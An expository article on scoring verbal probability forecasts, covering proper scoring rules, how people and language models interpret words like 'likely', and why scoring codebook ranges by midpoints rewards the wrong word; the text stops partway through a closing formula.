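# Scoring forecasts made in words when listeners read the words differently

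## What does a proper scoring rule do, and where do words enter?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast after the event. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the formula converts that number and the actual weather into a penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace such rules to meteorologists, who wanted to summarize how well their forecasts performed. Economists now also use them to elicit people's beliefs, statisticians to fit models, and public forecasting tournaments to rank entrants. Most of the interest is in *proper* rules, under which a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes.

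That guarantee is a theorem about numerical forecasts, but many forecasts are made in words. An analyst might write that a coup is "likely", or a doctor might say that a complication is "unlikely". To score such a forecast, someone has to decide what number the word stands for, and the forecaster and her listener may choose different numbers.

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes an American intelligence estimate that its writers and readers understood differently. In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, on which Kent served, concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the Board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues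 had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow Board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance.

### Scoring a number

Brier (1950) proposed the best-known proper scoring rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport what they expected. He had observed that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to analyze the weather, and they might then start "hedging" or "playing the system" by shading their forecasts to suit the score. In the study of language, a hedge is instead a word or phrase that signals less than full commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I am fairly sure".

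For a yes-or-no event, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let r be the probability the forecaster states. The Brier score is the squared difference between them, (r − y)². A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Brier's own version adds the squared differences for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is always twice the score defined here. The main alternative, the log score, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is infinite if that probability was zero. Both scores are losses, so lower is better. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

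Now let p be the forecaster's belief, the probability she privately assigns to the event. By her own lights she will pay (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p. Her expected Brier loss is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from the event's uncertainty and does not contain r, so she cannot change it. The term (r − p)² is zero when she states her belief and positive otherwise, so only stating p minimizes her expected loss. If her belief is 0.7, her expected loss is 0.21 when she says 70% and 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25 when she says 90%.

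The same algebra works with observed frequencies in place of beliefs, as Brier's own example shows. It rained on 3 of the 10 occasions he tabulated. A forecaster would have scored 0.42 on his scale by saying 30% every time, and 0.44 by saying 20% every time. Halving these scores gives 0.21 and 0.22, which differ by (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01.

For the log score, the expected loss is −p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope as r changes is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum again lies at r = p. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel split the expected loss under any proper rule into an entropy, which remains even when the forecaster states her belief, and a divergence, which is the added expected loss from stating something else. For the Brier score, the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (r − p)².

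Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property, including the absolute gap between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects to lose p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which for a belief of 0.7 is 0.7 − 0.4r. This falls as r rises to 1, so she expects to lose 0.42 if she reports 70% and only 0.30 if she reports 100%. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) states that the best report under absolute error is 1 whenever the belief is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. Someone who thinks an event slightly more likely than not and someone who is nearly sure of it would therefore both say "certain".

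Expected losses for a forecaster who believes 70% (natural logarithms):

| She states | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The same statement is best under both proper rules, but the rules penalize other statements differently. Under the Brier score, 50% and 90% are equally bad. Under the log score, the extra penalty for overconfidence at 90% is nearly twice that for underconfidence at 50% (0.154 against 0.082).

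A score is proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no statement has a lower expected loss than her actual belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a higher one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. A score that assigns a loss of 0 if the outcome falls on the side of 50% that the forecaster favored, and 1 if it falls on the other, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 70% cannot lower her expected loss by saying anything else, but 51% or 100% would give her the same expected loss, so the score gives her no reason to be exact.

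A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe, but it doesn't make their beliefs correct. The exercises in *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, illustrate this with two forecasters. Alice has the right probability for a repeated event and Babur has a wrong one. Alice will have lower losses over a long run, but Babur still expects to do best by reporting his own probability.

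Calibration, a separate property, is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Brier checked it on 85 rain forecasts and found that the stated chances rose and fell with the actual frequency of rain but were too high at the top of the range. When forecasters gave 80% or more, it rained about half the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell wet days from dry ones, but a proper score rewards both skills. Someone who said 30% on each of Brier's ten occasions would have been perfectly calibrated, with a loss of 0.21 on the single-event scale, while the actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, averaged about 0.095.

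### The route from belief to score

A forecast in words takes a longer route to its score:

belief → word → listener's reading → score

The forecaster holds a belief p and picks a word. A listener (a client, an official scorer, perhaps a language model) interprets the word as a probability, called the reading. The scoring rule then compares the reading with the outcome. When the forecast is a number and the listener takes it at face value, the reading is the stated number, so r can stand for both.

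The expected Brier loss is still (r − p)² + p(1 − p), because the algebra doesn't depend on where r came from. But a forecaster who speaks in words no longer sets r herself. She chooses only the word, and the listener turns it into r.

So the theorem covers only the last link, identifying the best reading for a given belief. Whether any word will produce that reading in a particular listener depends on how the listener understands the word, which no property of the score can determine.

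Kent's figures show how much the scorer's reading can change the expected loss when the forecaster's belief and phrase stay the same. Kent's belief was 65%. If a scorer had read "serious possibility" as 65%, his expected loss would have been 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. If the scorer had read it as 80%, like the boldest member of the Board, the loss would have been 0.25. At the most cautious member's 20%, it would have been 0.43, far worse than the 0.25 that anyone can secure on any question by saying 50%. The Board's disagreement was not unusual. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%.

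Words are also coarser than numbers. Suppose the forecaster believes 70%, and the listener reads one available word as 60% and the next one up as 80%. Both words have the same expected Brier score, 0.01 worse than if the listener had read 70%. Under the log score, the weaker word is slightly better in expectation (0.632 against 0.639). The best word can therefore depend on which score is used, even though 70% is the best number to report under every strictly proper score.

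Some recent work on language models fixes the readings in advance. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to express confidence, assigns a set confidence value to each token (unit of text) that the model may use to express it, then applies a version of the Brier score to those values. A theorem in the paper shows that the loss is smallest when the model puts all its weight on the token whose value is closest to the true chance that its answer is correct. The result is sound, but it takes the designers' values as given, and experiments would have to test whether people read the tokens the same way.

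### Three things "honest" can mean

Proper scores are meant to protect a kind of honesty that meteorologists call consistency. Brooks and Doswell (1996), summarizing a scheme of Allan Murphy's, define it as how well a forecast corresponds to the forecaster's best judgment. They distinguish it from quality, the match between forecasts and observations, and from value, the benefit to users. Their own analysis can't address consistency, as they concede, because an outsider can see the forecast and the weather but not the forecaster's judgment.

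A number corresponds to a forecaster's belief if it equals the probability she has in mind, but a word doesn't equal any number, so it needs another standard. Three are plausible. The forecaster can choose the word she would ordinarily use for her belief. She can use a codebook, an official table that assigns each probability word a range of numbers, and choose the word whose range contains her belief. Or she can choose the word that will give her listener the same belief she has.

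If she may speak in numbers and the listener takes them at face value, she need not choose between these standards. "70%" is what she would naturally say, it is what any sensible table would have her say, and it gives the listener 70%. With words the standards can come apart. Take a forecaster who believes 70% and would normally call that "a good chance". Her office uses the chart that Kent drew up after the Yugoslav episode, in which "probable" means 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "highly likely" is a synonym for "almost certain", about 93%. Her client has never seen the chart and is wary of experts. Suppose he reads her words like this:

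| Word | Standard it meets | Client's reading | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a good chance" | her ordinary usage | 50% | 0.25 |
| "probable" | the codebook | 60% | 0.22 |
| "highly likely" | gives the client her belief | 70% | 0.21 |

If the score uses the client's readings, she does best by writing "highly likely". She wouldn't use that phrase for a 70% chance in conversation, and a colleague who checked the chart would accuse her of exaggerating. If her office instead scores her by the chart's central values, "probable" counts as 75% and carries an expected penalty of about 0.21, while "highly likely" counts as 93% and carries one of 0.26. Her belief and the formula are the same in both cases, so the kind of honesty the score rewards depends on whose readings it uses.

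Kent ran into the same difficulty with real readers. Some people in the intelligence community, whom he called the "poets", opposed his chart. He conceded that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that they would miss the precise meaning of a carefully chosen word. Even colleagues who shared his taste for precision had competing tables, and the photo-interpreters' "probable" was close to his "almost certain".

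Kent also noticed that his chart could mislead. An analyst who sees a 30% chance of something important should call it "improbable", according to the chart. Kent warned that this would probably convey a much more negative view than the analyst intended. If a reader took "improbable" to mean 10%, the expected loss would rise from 0.21 to 0.25, even though the analyst had followed the chart exactly.

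## How differently do people and language models read the same probability word?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured how people read probability words, usually by asking what number between 0 and 100% a word expresses. The average answers fall in a sensible order, but individual answers vary widely around them, so the average may be a poor predictor of how a particular listener will read a forecast.

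### Averages and spreads

In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 studies with 11 to 683 participants each and calculated an average reading for each of 35 expressions. The averages rose fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. "Impossible" averages above zero because nobody can answer below zero, so a few stray answers are enough to pull the average up. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed from one another by more than chance would explain. Some studies asked about words in isolation and others about medicine, banking or gambling, and Vogel and colleagues list this mixture as a limitation.

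*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) avoided some of the mixture by reviewing only studies of lay adults reading health information. Twenty-four of these studies asked for numbers, and the table shows their results for six common words. The last column gives standard deviations from an experiment on intelligence forecasts in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average.

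| Word | Pooled average | Lowest and highest study averages | Range of individual answers | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% | no figure |
| unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% | 20.7 |
| possible | 43% | 37–62% | no figure | no figure |
| probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% | no figure |
| likely | 72% | 66–94% | no figure | 13.0 |
| very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% | 12.9 |

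Standard deviations are a better guide to disagreement than the ranges of individual answers. The ranges come from only four studies, and one eccentric respondent can greatly widen a range. Wintle and colleagues found that people disagreed more about words suggesting an event won't happen than about words suggesting it will. The standard deviation was about 21 points for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". The researchers suggest that people have less practice with unlikely events, because they are more likely to notice things that happen than things that don't.

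The table's pooled average is least certain for "possible", with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 50%, compared with 70% to 74% for "likely". Individuals can still disagree widely about a word whose average has a narrow interval. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. This disagreement persists in larger samples. Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, collected numbers for 19 phrases from more than 5,000 people in an online quiz, and answers to the same phrase again varied widely.

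The average reading of a word can also be far from what the writer meant. European guidelines for drug labels use "rare" for side effects that occur in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. Lay readers take it to mean about 10% on average, which is at least 100 times too high.

### Does it help to show readers the numbers?

Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers come closer to the intended meaning when they can see the US intelligence codebook. Their 924 participants, about half of them Australian, read eight sentences from real intelligence reports. One said the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. The others could also click through to the codebook, hover over the word to see its official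 range, or read that range in brackets beside the word.

| What readers had | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 59% |
| A link to the codebook | 39% | 64% |
| A pop-up with the range | 40% | 65% |
| The range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up had little effect, partly because fewer than half of the people who had them used them. Those who opened the codebook did so for only about two of the eight sentences. The overlap figures somewhat understate agreement, because a reader who gives a narrow range inside the official one counts as agreeing only in part. For a score that needs a single number, readers' best estimates matter more than the overlap figures.

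Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, asked whether a probability word adds anything once the reader has the numbers. They showed 1,202 people NATO's table of probability words, sometimes without its numbers, and then one forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Depending on the version, an analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die. Participants saw the word alone, the word with its official range (60–90% for "likely", 10–40% for "unlikely"), or the range alone.

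Among people who had seen the full table, 40% of those given the word alone put their best estimate inside the official range. The figure was 69% both for those given the word with the range and for those given the range alone, so adding the word made no difference. About three in ten readers with the range printed in front of them gave a best estimate outside it. Most participants also did not have one precise number in mind. Their lowest and highest estimates were 32 points apart on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between formats.

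About 37% of the readers who saw only a word gave a best estimate within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw both a word and numbers and 6% of those who saw only numbers. As a result, the median reading was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". If a listener reads every word as 50%, the forecaster's choice of word can't affect her score. About 11% of the word-only group gave roughly 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people found it hard to connect the word with a number.

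The scenario may have made this worse, because the forecast concerned *half* of the civilians, which could have prompted readers to answer 50%. When Mandel and Irwin left out the people who had answered 50%, the medians for both words moved into NATO's ranges. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, which had no such cue, "unlikely" averaged 29% and "likely" 73%, a gap of 44 points. They contrast this with an earlier study of climate reports by Budescu and colleagues, where the averages were 44% and 54%, a gap of 10 points.

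### What moves a reading

Part of the difference between experiments comes from context. When Wintle and colleagues asked about words outside a sentence, the average for "unlikely" was 22%, 7 points lower than in the intelligence sentences. The average for "likely" hardly changed, from 73% to 75%. Some participants had seen official ranges beside the words in the sentences, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of context.

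People's own views also affect how they read a forecast. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes evidence that each person reads a given word fairly consistently, though people differ from one another. It also cites studies that found less consistency, and offers the perceived base rate, or how often the reader thinks such events happen, as a partial explanation. Someone who believes coups are rare might read "a coup is likely" as 60% and "rain is likely" as 80%. In the climate research by Budescu and colleagues, readings also varied with people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change.

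In the health studies, the severity of the outcome had a modest effect on how people read probability words. Andreadis and colleagues found that, on average, people read "rare" as 10% for a severe event and 14% for a mild one, and "common" as 43% and 51%. Base rates could also explain this, since readers may assume that severe side effects are less frequent than mild ones. The same review cites evidence that polite speakers choose words that convey lower risks, so a listener who suspects that a doctor is being tactful has reason to infer a higher risk than her words usually convey.

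A phrase can also direct attention towards an event or away from it. "There is some possibility that the treatment will help" makes people think of reasons why it might work, while "it is quite uncertain that the treatment will help" makes them think of reasons why it might not. In an earlier experiment described by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read "some possibility" as when they read "quite uncertain", even though a control group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation.

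If a scorer asks listeners for a number, "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" may earn the same score even though they lead to different decisions. Most of the measurements in this section have the same weakness. They record the number people give when a researcher asks for one, often about an isolated word and with nothing at stake. They can't show what probability, if any, people have in mind when they decide whether to have an operation or send troops.

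### Speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

On average, people prefer to express probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Erev and Cohen (1990) called this the "preference paradox" in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, and several other studies have also found it.

Professionals often express probabilities in words. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words. In a survey that Andreadis and colleagues cite, only about 35% of obstetrician-gynecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. Patients mostly want numbers. Andreadis and colleagues found 12 samples of people who had stated a preference, and in 10 of them a majority, ranging from 54% to 95%, wanted numbers, either alone or with words. In the other two, 53% of a group of parents preferred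 words for information about newborn care, as did 52% of a group of women attending breast cancer follow-up.

Speakers choose words over numbers because they find words easier, and many doubt that their listeners can handle numbers. The psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982 that speakers may also like words because forecasts made in words are harder to check for accuracy.

*Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments* (1993) reports nearly identical probability scores for judgments made in words and in numbers, although people were more overconfident when they used words. Collins and Mandel found that after a low-probability forecast, numbers helped a forecaster's credibility more if the event happened, and words helped more if it didn't. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

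### How language models read the words

A language model may act as the listener, turning forecasts made in words into numbers, or as the speaker. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models as listeners in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They presented 11 expressions one at a time, ten times each, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages from Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz's older synthesis of 20 human studies.

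Taken together, the models put the words in the same order as people do. Models and people agreed almost perfectly on the fixed points "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They disagreed most about "possible", which averaged about 51% across models and about 37% among people. In the human studies, readings of that word fall into two clusters, one near zero and one near 50%, perhaps because some people take it to mean only that the event can't be ruled out.

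Away from the fixed points, the models gave higher numbers than people did for both positive and negative words. The gap looked about two points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but that difference might be due to chance. If a model also chooses its words by this scale, a person who hears "unlikely" from it will tend to infer a lower probability than the model assigned.

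The models read "unlikely" and "likely" more symmetrically than people did. Perfectly symmetrical readings would add up to 100%. People's average readings add up to 85%, and the models' add up to about 96%. Suppose an analyst can write either "success is unlikely" or "failure is likely". If readers subtract the chance of failure from 100% to get the chance of success, the second wording gives people a figure 15 points higher than the first, but gives the models one only about 4 points higher.

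Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their numbers stayed higher than people's. It also caused GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, to sometimes misuse the scale, and in one attempt it gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Several larger models became less consistent about "possible" when they had to give reasons, perhaps because they switched between its two meanings.

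Petridis and colleagues also ran a round-trip test, in which they gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the same model what number that word stood for. If a model calls 83% "very likely" and then reads "very likely" as 90%, the error is 7 points. Some error is unavoidable, because a model has fewer words than there are numbers. If its words map to k different values, the average error over the whole scale can't fall below about 25/k points. GPT-5.5's words mapped to 15 values, so its minimum was about 1.7 points, and its actual average error was 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 6.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 15. A model that answered 50 every time would average 25, and four small models did worse.

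A good round trip shows only that a model is consistent with itself. It could use "likely" for 40% every time, read it back as 40%, and still mislead everyone else. The comparison with people is also limited because the human averages are decades old and the researchers used a single wording for each type of question. They also deliberately left out any speaker or event, though they cite earlier work by Belém and colleagues in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People do this too, but much less. When a model converts forecasts for scoring, its own estimate of the event's probability may therefore affect how it reads the forecaster's words.

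### How language models use the words

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models as speakers. They simulated the output of a prediction system by drawing 100 probabilities from a distribution with a known peak, then asked each model to describe the result using one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The supposed subject of the predictions varied from floods and cancer to restaurants and trips to see the aurora.

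The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same input again, but they were worse at keeping the phrases in order of probability across different inputs. For example, a model would score lower if it called one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call this miscalibration, though they don't mean a mismatch with observed frequencies. Their measure also penalizes a model for leaving some of the seven phrases unused, so a low score doesn't always mean that the phrases were out of order. Changing only the subject could change the results. Telling the models where the distribution peaked made them less sensitive to the subject but didn't eliminate the miscalibration. Most of the nine models were small, so the findings are weaker evidence about large models.

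Another way to study a model's usage is to check how often it is right when it uses a particular phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer questions and express their confidence in words. They then searched for the numerical value of each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were correct, while encouraging similarly worded phrases to have similar values. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the results were far from human readings:

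| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| "confident" | 84% | 90% |
| "almost certain" | 68% | 92% |
| "think" | 65% | 49% |
| "very likely" | 36% | 85% |
| "likely" | 0% | 66% |

These fitted values describe how often GPT-4o was right when it used each phrase on one set of questions, not what it would answer if asked what "very likely" means. Some of them look unreliable. A value of zero for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word, but a more plausible explanation is that there were only a handful of examples. "Very likely" also has exactly the same fitted value as "can" and "reasonable to assume", which again suggests that there may have been too little data to tell phrases apart.

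There is firmer evidence that a listener who knows only what people mean by these words can be badly misled about when GPT-4o is right. Duan and colleagues measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence value than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. When they converted GPT-4o's words to numbers using a table of how people read them, the result on school math problems was 0.41, worse than guessing. With values fitted to the model's own answers, it rose to about 0.6.

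All of these experiments were in English. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied how people read a model's hedges in seven languages. They used GPT-5 mini to write answers with varying confidence and chose 80 in each language. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have in each answer. The two differed by an average of 22 points in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. Terranova and colleagues therefore represent each hedge as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number.

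Readings also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence in the least certain answers than English, French or German speakers did. Japanese speakers saw less confidence in the most certain answers than speakers of most other languages. It is hard to know how much of this comes from the readers, because each language had only seven to ten annotators and the model wrote hedges separately for each language. The Italian phrases, for example, may have been stronger than the English ones.

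The study probably understates how much people disagree. Terranova and colleagues tried to catch careless workers by excluding annotators who put the upper limit for a clearly doubtful answer above 60%, or the lower limit for a clearly confident one below 40%. That rule would also exclude attentive annotators who read the words in an unusual way.

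## Does a proper score still work when everyone uses an agreed codebook?

If everyone agrees on one reading for each word and the forecaster knows it, she can work out which word will give her the best expected score. The best word can depend on the scoring rule, as in the earlier example with readings of 60% and 80%.

### Where one word gives way to the next

Suppose the scorer counts "likely" as 75% and "almost certain" as 95%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with belief p who picks a word counted as r has an expected loss of (r − p)² + p(1 − p), so she should pick the word whose r is closer to p. She should switch from "likely" to "almost certain" when her belief passes 85%, the midpoint between the two.

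Under the log score, she switches at the belief that gives both words the same expected loss:

Suppose everyone agrees that one word means a probability of 0.75 and another means 0.95, and forecasts are scored with the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who believes the event has probability p expects the same loss from either word when −p log 0.75 − (1 − p) log 0.25 = −p log 0.95 − (1 − p) log 0.05, which gives p = 1.609 / (1.609 + 0.236) ≈ 0.872. If these are the only two words available, the forecaster minimizes expected loss by choosing the 0.75 word when p is below 0.872 and the 0.95 word when it is above.

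A forecaster who believes 86% should therefore write "almost certain" if her office uses the Brier score (an expected penalty of 0.129 against 0.133) and "likely" if it uses the log score (0.441 against 0.464). The log score makes her more cautious because it penalizes a confident miss so heavily. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is 3.00 for "almost certain" and 1.39 for "likely". The two scores differ even more at the top of the scale. If the codebook also had "certain", read as 100%, she should use it from 97.5% upwards under the Brier score, but under the log score only if she had no doubt at all.

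*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) sets out the terms meteorologists use for the link between a score and the wording it rewards. A *directive* is a rule for turning a belief into a forecast, such as "write 'almost certain' above 85%". A score is *consistent* with a directive if forecasters minimize their expected loss by following it. If an office publishes only a reading for each word, whoever chooses the score also determines the directive.

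Under some scores, the switching point even differs from one event to another. Weather services often use "equitable" scores, which give every constant forecast the same expected score when outcomes follow the local climate. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, show that under one popular score of this type, a forecaster choosing between a warning and no warning does best to warn whenever the probability exceeds the event's usual frequency. If the event happens less than 1% of the time, she should warn even when she thinks its probability is only 1%. A forecaster who wants the best expected score can't follow one codebook for all events, because the same probability would call for one word for a rare event and another for a common one.

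### The flaw in scoring by midpoints

Official codebooks usually give each word a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. The best-known American codebook is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of its two sets of terms, and the directive strongly discourages mixing them. The table shows both sets and their ranges. The last three columns are calculated from the ranges and show each midpoint and the belief at which a forecaster scored by midpoints would do best to move up to the next word.

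| Term | Alternative | Official range | Midpoint | Moves up at (Brier) | Moves up at (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% | 3% | 7.75% | 6.7% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 21.4% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% | 32.5% | 41.25% | 41.1% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50% | 58.75% | 58.9% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 78.6% |
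| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% | 87.5% | 92.25% | 93.3% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% | 97% | – | – |

Converting these ranges to their midpoints gives the wrong switching points between words. According to the directive, an analyst who thinks an event has a 78% chance should write "likely". But her expected Brier loss would be 0.1826 for "likely" and 0.1806 for "very likely", so she would expect a better score from using the wrong word.

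The same thing happens at all six boundaries. Across 18 of the 98 percentage points between 1% and 99%, an analyst can expect a better Brier score from the wrong word than from the right one. Under the log score, this is true of about 14 points. The analyst at 78% would still get her best expected log score from the right word, but at 79% she would not.

Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, prove that scoring midpoints with the Brier score is proper only if all the ranges are equally wide. They assume that the forecaster has an exact probability in mind and must report the range containing it. Under midpoint scoring, the forecaster gets the best expected score by switching from one word to the next halfway between their midpoints. If the ranges differ in width, that point lies inside the wider one, away from the official boundary by a quarter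 of the difference in widths. "Likely" covers 25 points and "very likely" covers 15, so the switch falls 2.5 points too low.

No set of numbers for Directive 203's words can keep the words in order and make the Brier score switch between them at the directive's boundaries. Suppose "roughly even chance" counts as 50%. For the score to switch at 55%, "likely" must count as 60%. For it to switch at 80%, "very likely" must then count as 100%, and for it to switch at 95%, "almost certain" must count as 90%, which is less than "very likely". Other values for "roughly even chance" also fail, because the words above it stay in order only if it counts as less than 45%, and the words below it only if it counts as more than 55%.

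Mitchell and Ferro estimated how often the flaw would matter by treating exact rain probabilities from the British and Australian weather services as the forecasters' beliefs. They then worked out which range a forecaster would report to get the best expected midpoint score. For forecasts 12 hours ahead, that range would exclude her belief about 5% of the time at Heathrow and 11.5% at Perth. Across all the Australian sites and lead times, the figure varied from roughly 0% to 20%.

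The pattern of misreports depended on the codebook as well as the weather. The Australian ranges are narrowest near 0% and 100%, and the misreports at Perth were concentrated near those extremes, with low probabilities understated and high ones overstated. When Mitchell and Ferro applied the Australian ranges to Heathrow, the misreports followed much the same pattern.

The forecasters' measured skill barely changed, so an office that only wanted to rank its forecasters might never notice the flaw, even though its clients would still receive the wrong words. A human analyst is unlikely to change her wording for an expected gain of 0.002, but software trained to optimize the score would. Taggart and colleagues warn that an automated product could score better than its competitors on a badly chosen measure and still serve its users worse.

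### Charging at the boundaries

The flaw disappears if the scorer stops turning words into numbers and looks only at which side of each boundary the word falls on. For a boundary t, the rule is:

- if the word's range is above t and the event doesn't happen, charge t
- if the word's range is below t and the event happens, charge 1 − t.

The forecaster's loss is the sum of these charges over all the boundaries. To see why this works, take one boundary and a forecaster with belief p. A word above the boundary has an expected charge of (1 − p)t, and a word below it has an expected charge of p(1 − t). The first minus the second is

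(1 − p)t − p(1 − t) = t − p.

Choosing a word above the boundary therefore gives a lower expected penalty when p is greater than t, and choosing one below it does so when p is less than t. The word whose range contains p is on the better side of every boundary, so no other word can have a lower expected total penalty.

In Directive 203, "likely" is above the boundaries at 5, 20, 45 and 55% and below those at 80 and 95%. Its penalty is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.25 if the event doesn't happen and 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 if it does. The penalties for "very likely" are 2.05 and 0.05. The analyst who believes 78% now has an expected penalty of 0.47 with "likely" and 0.49 with "very likely", so the codebook's word for 78%, "likely", also has the lower expected penalty.

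If she believes exactly 80%, both words have an expected penalty of 0.45. The directive puts 80% in both ranges, which is harmless for scoring. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) explains that any theory of forecasts with a limited set of answers has to accept more than one correct answer in such borderline cases.

Taggart and colleagues use this rule for forecasts such as a "low", "medium" or "high" chance of lightning, with boundaries at 33% and 67%. They also let the scorer give each boundary a weight that multiplies both of its penalties. The weights don't affect which word is best for a given belief, but they do affect how forecasters compare with one another, because skill at telling which side of a boundary an event belongs on counts for more when that boundary has a heavy weight.

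The charges correspond to the avoidable losses in a simple decision. Suppose an attack on an embassy would cost 100 if the staff stayed, and evacuating them would cost 80 and prevent that loss. Evacuation is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 80%, so the ambassador evacuates when she reads "very likely" or "almost certain". If she evacuates and no attack comes, she has wasted 80. If she stays and the attack comes, she loses 100, which is 20 more than evacuating would have cost. These avoidable losses of 80 and 20 are in the same proportion as the charges at the 80% boundary, 0.80 and 0.20. Taggart and colleagues suggest choosing weights according to how much errors at each boundary matter to users.

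Mitchell and Ferro's repaired version of the Brier score is even easier to calculate. For a word whose range runs from a to b, the loss is

(y − a)(y − b),

where y is again 1 or 0, depending on the outcome. "Likely" costs 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 if the event doesn't happen and 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09 if it does. This is the boundary rule again, with each boundary weighted by the combined width of the two ranges that meet there.

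The formula also shows what was wrong with midpoints. If m is the midpoint of the range, then

(y − m)² = (y − a)(y − b) + (b − a)²/4.

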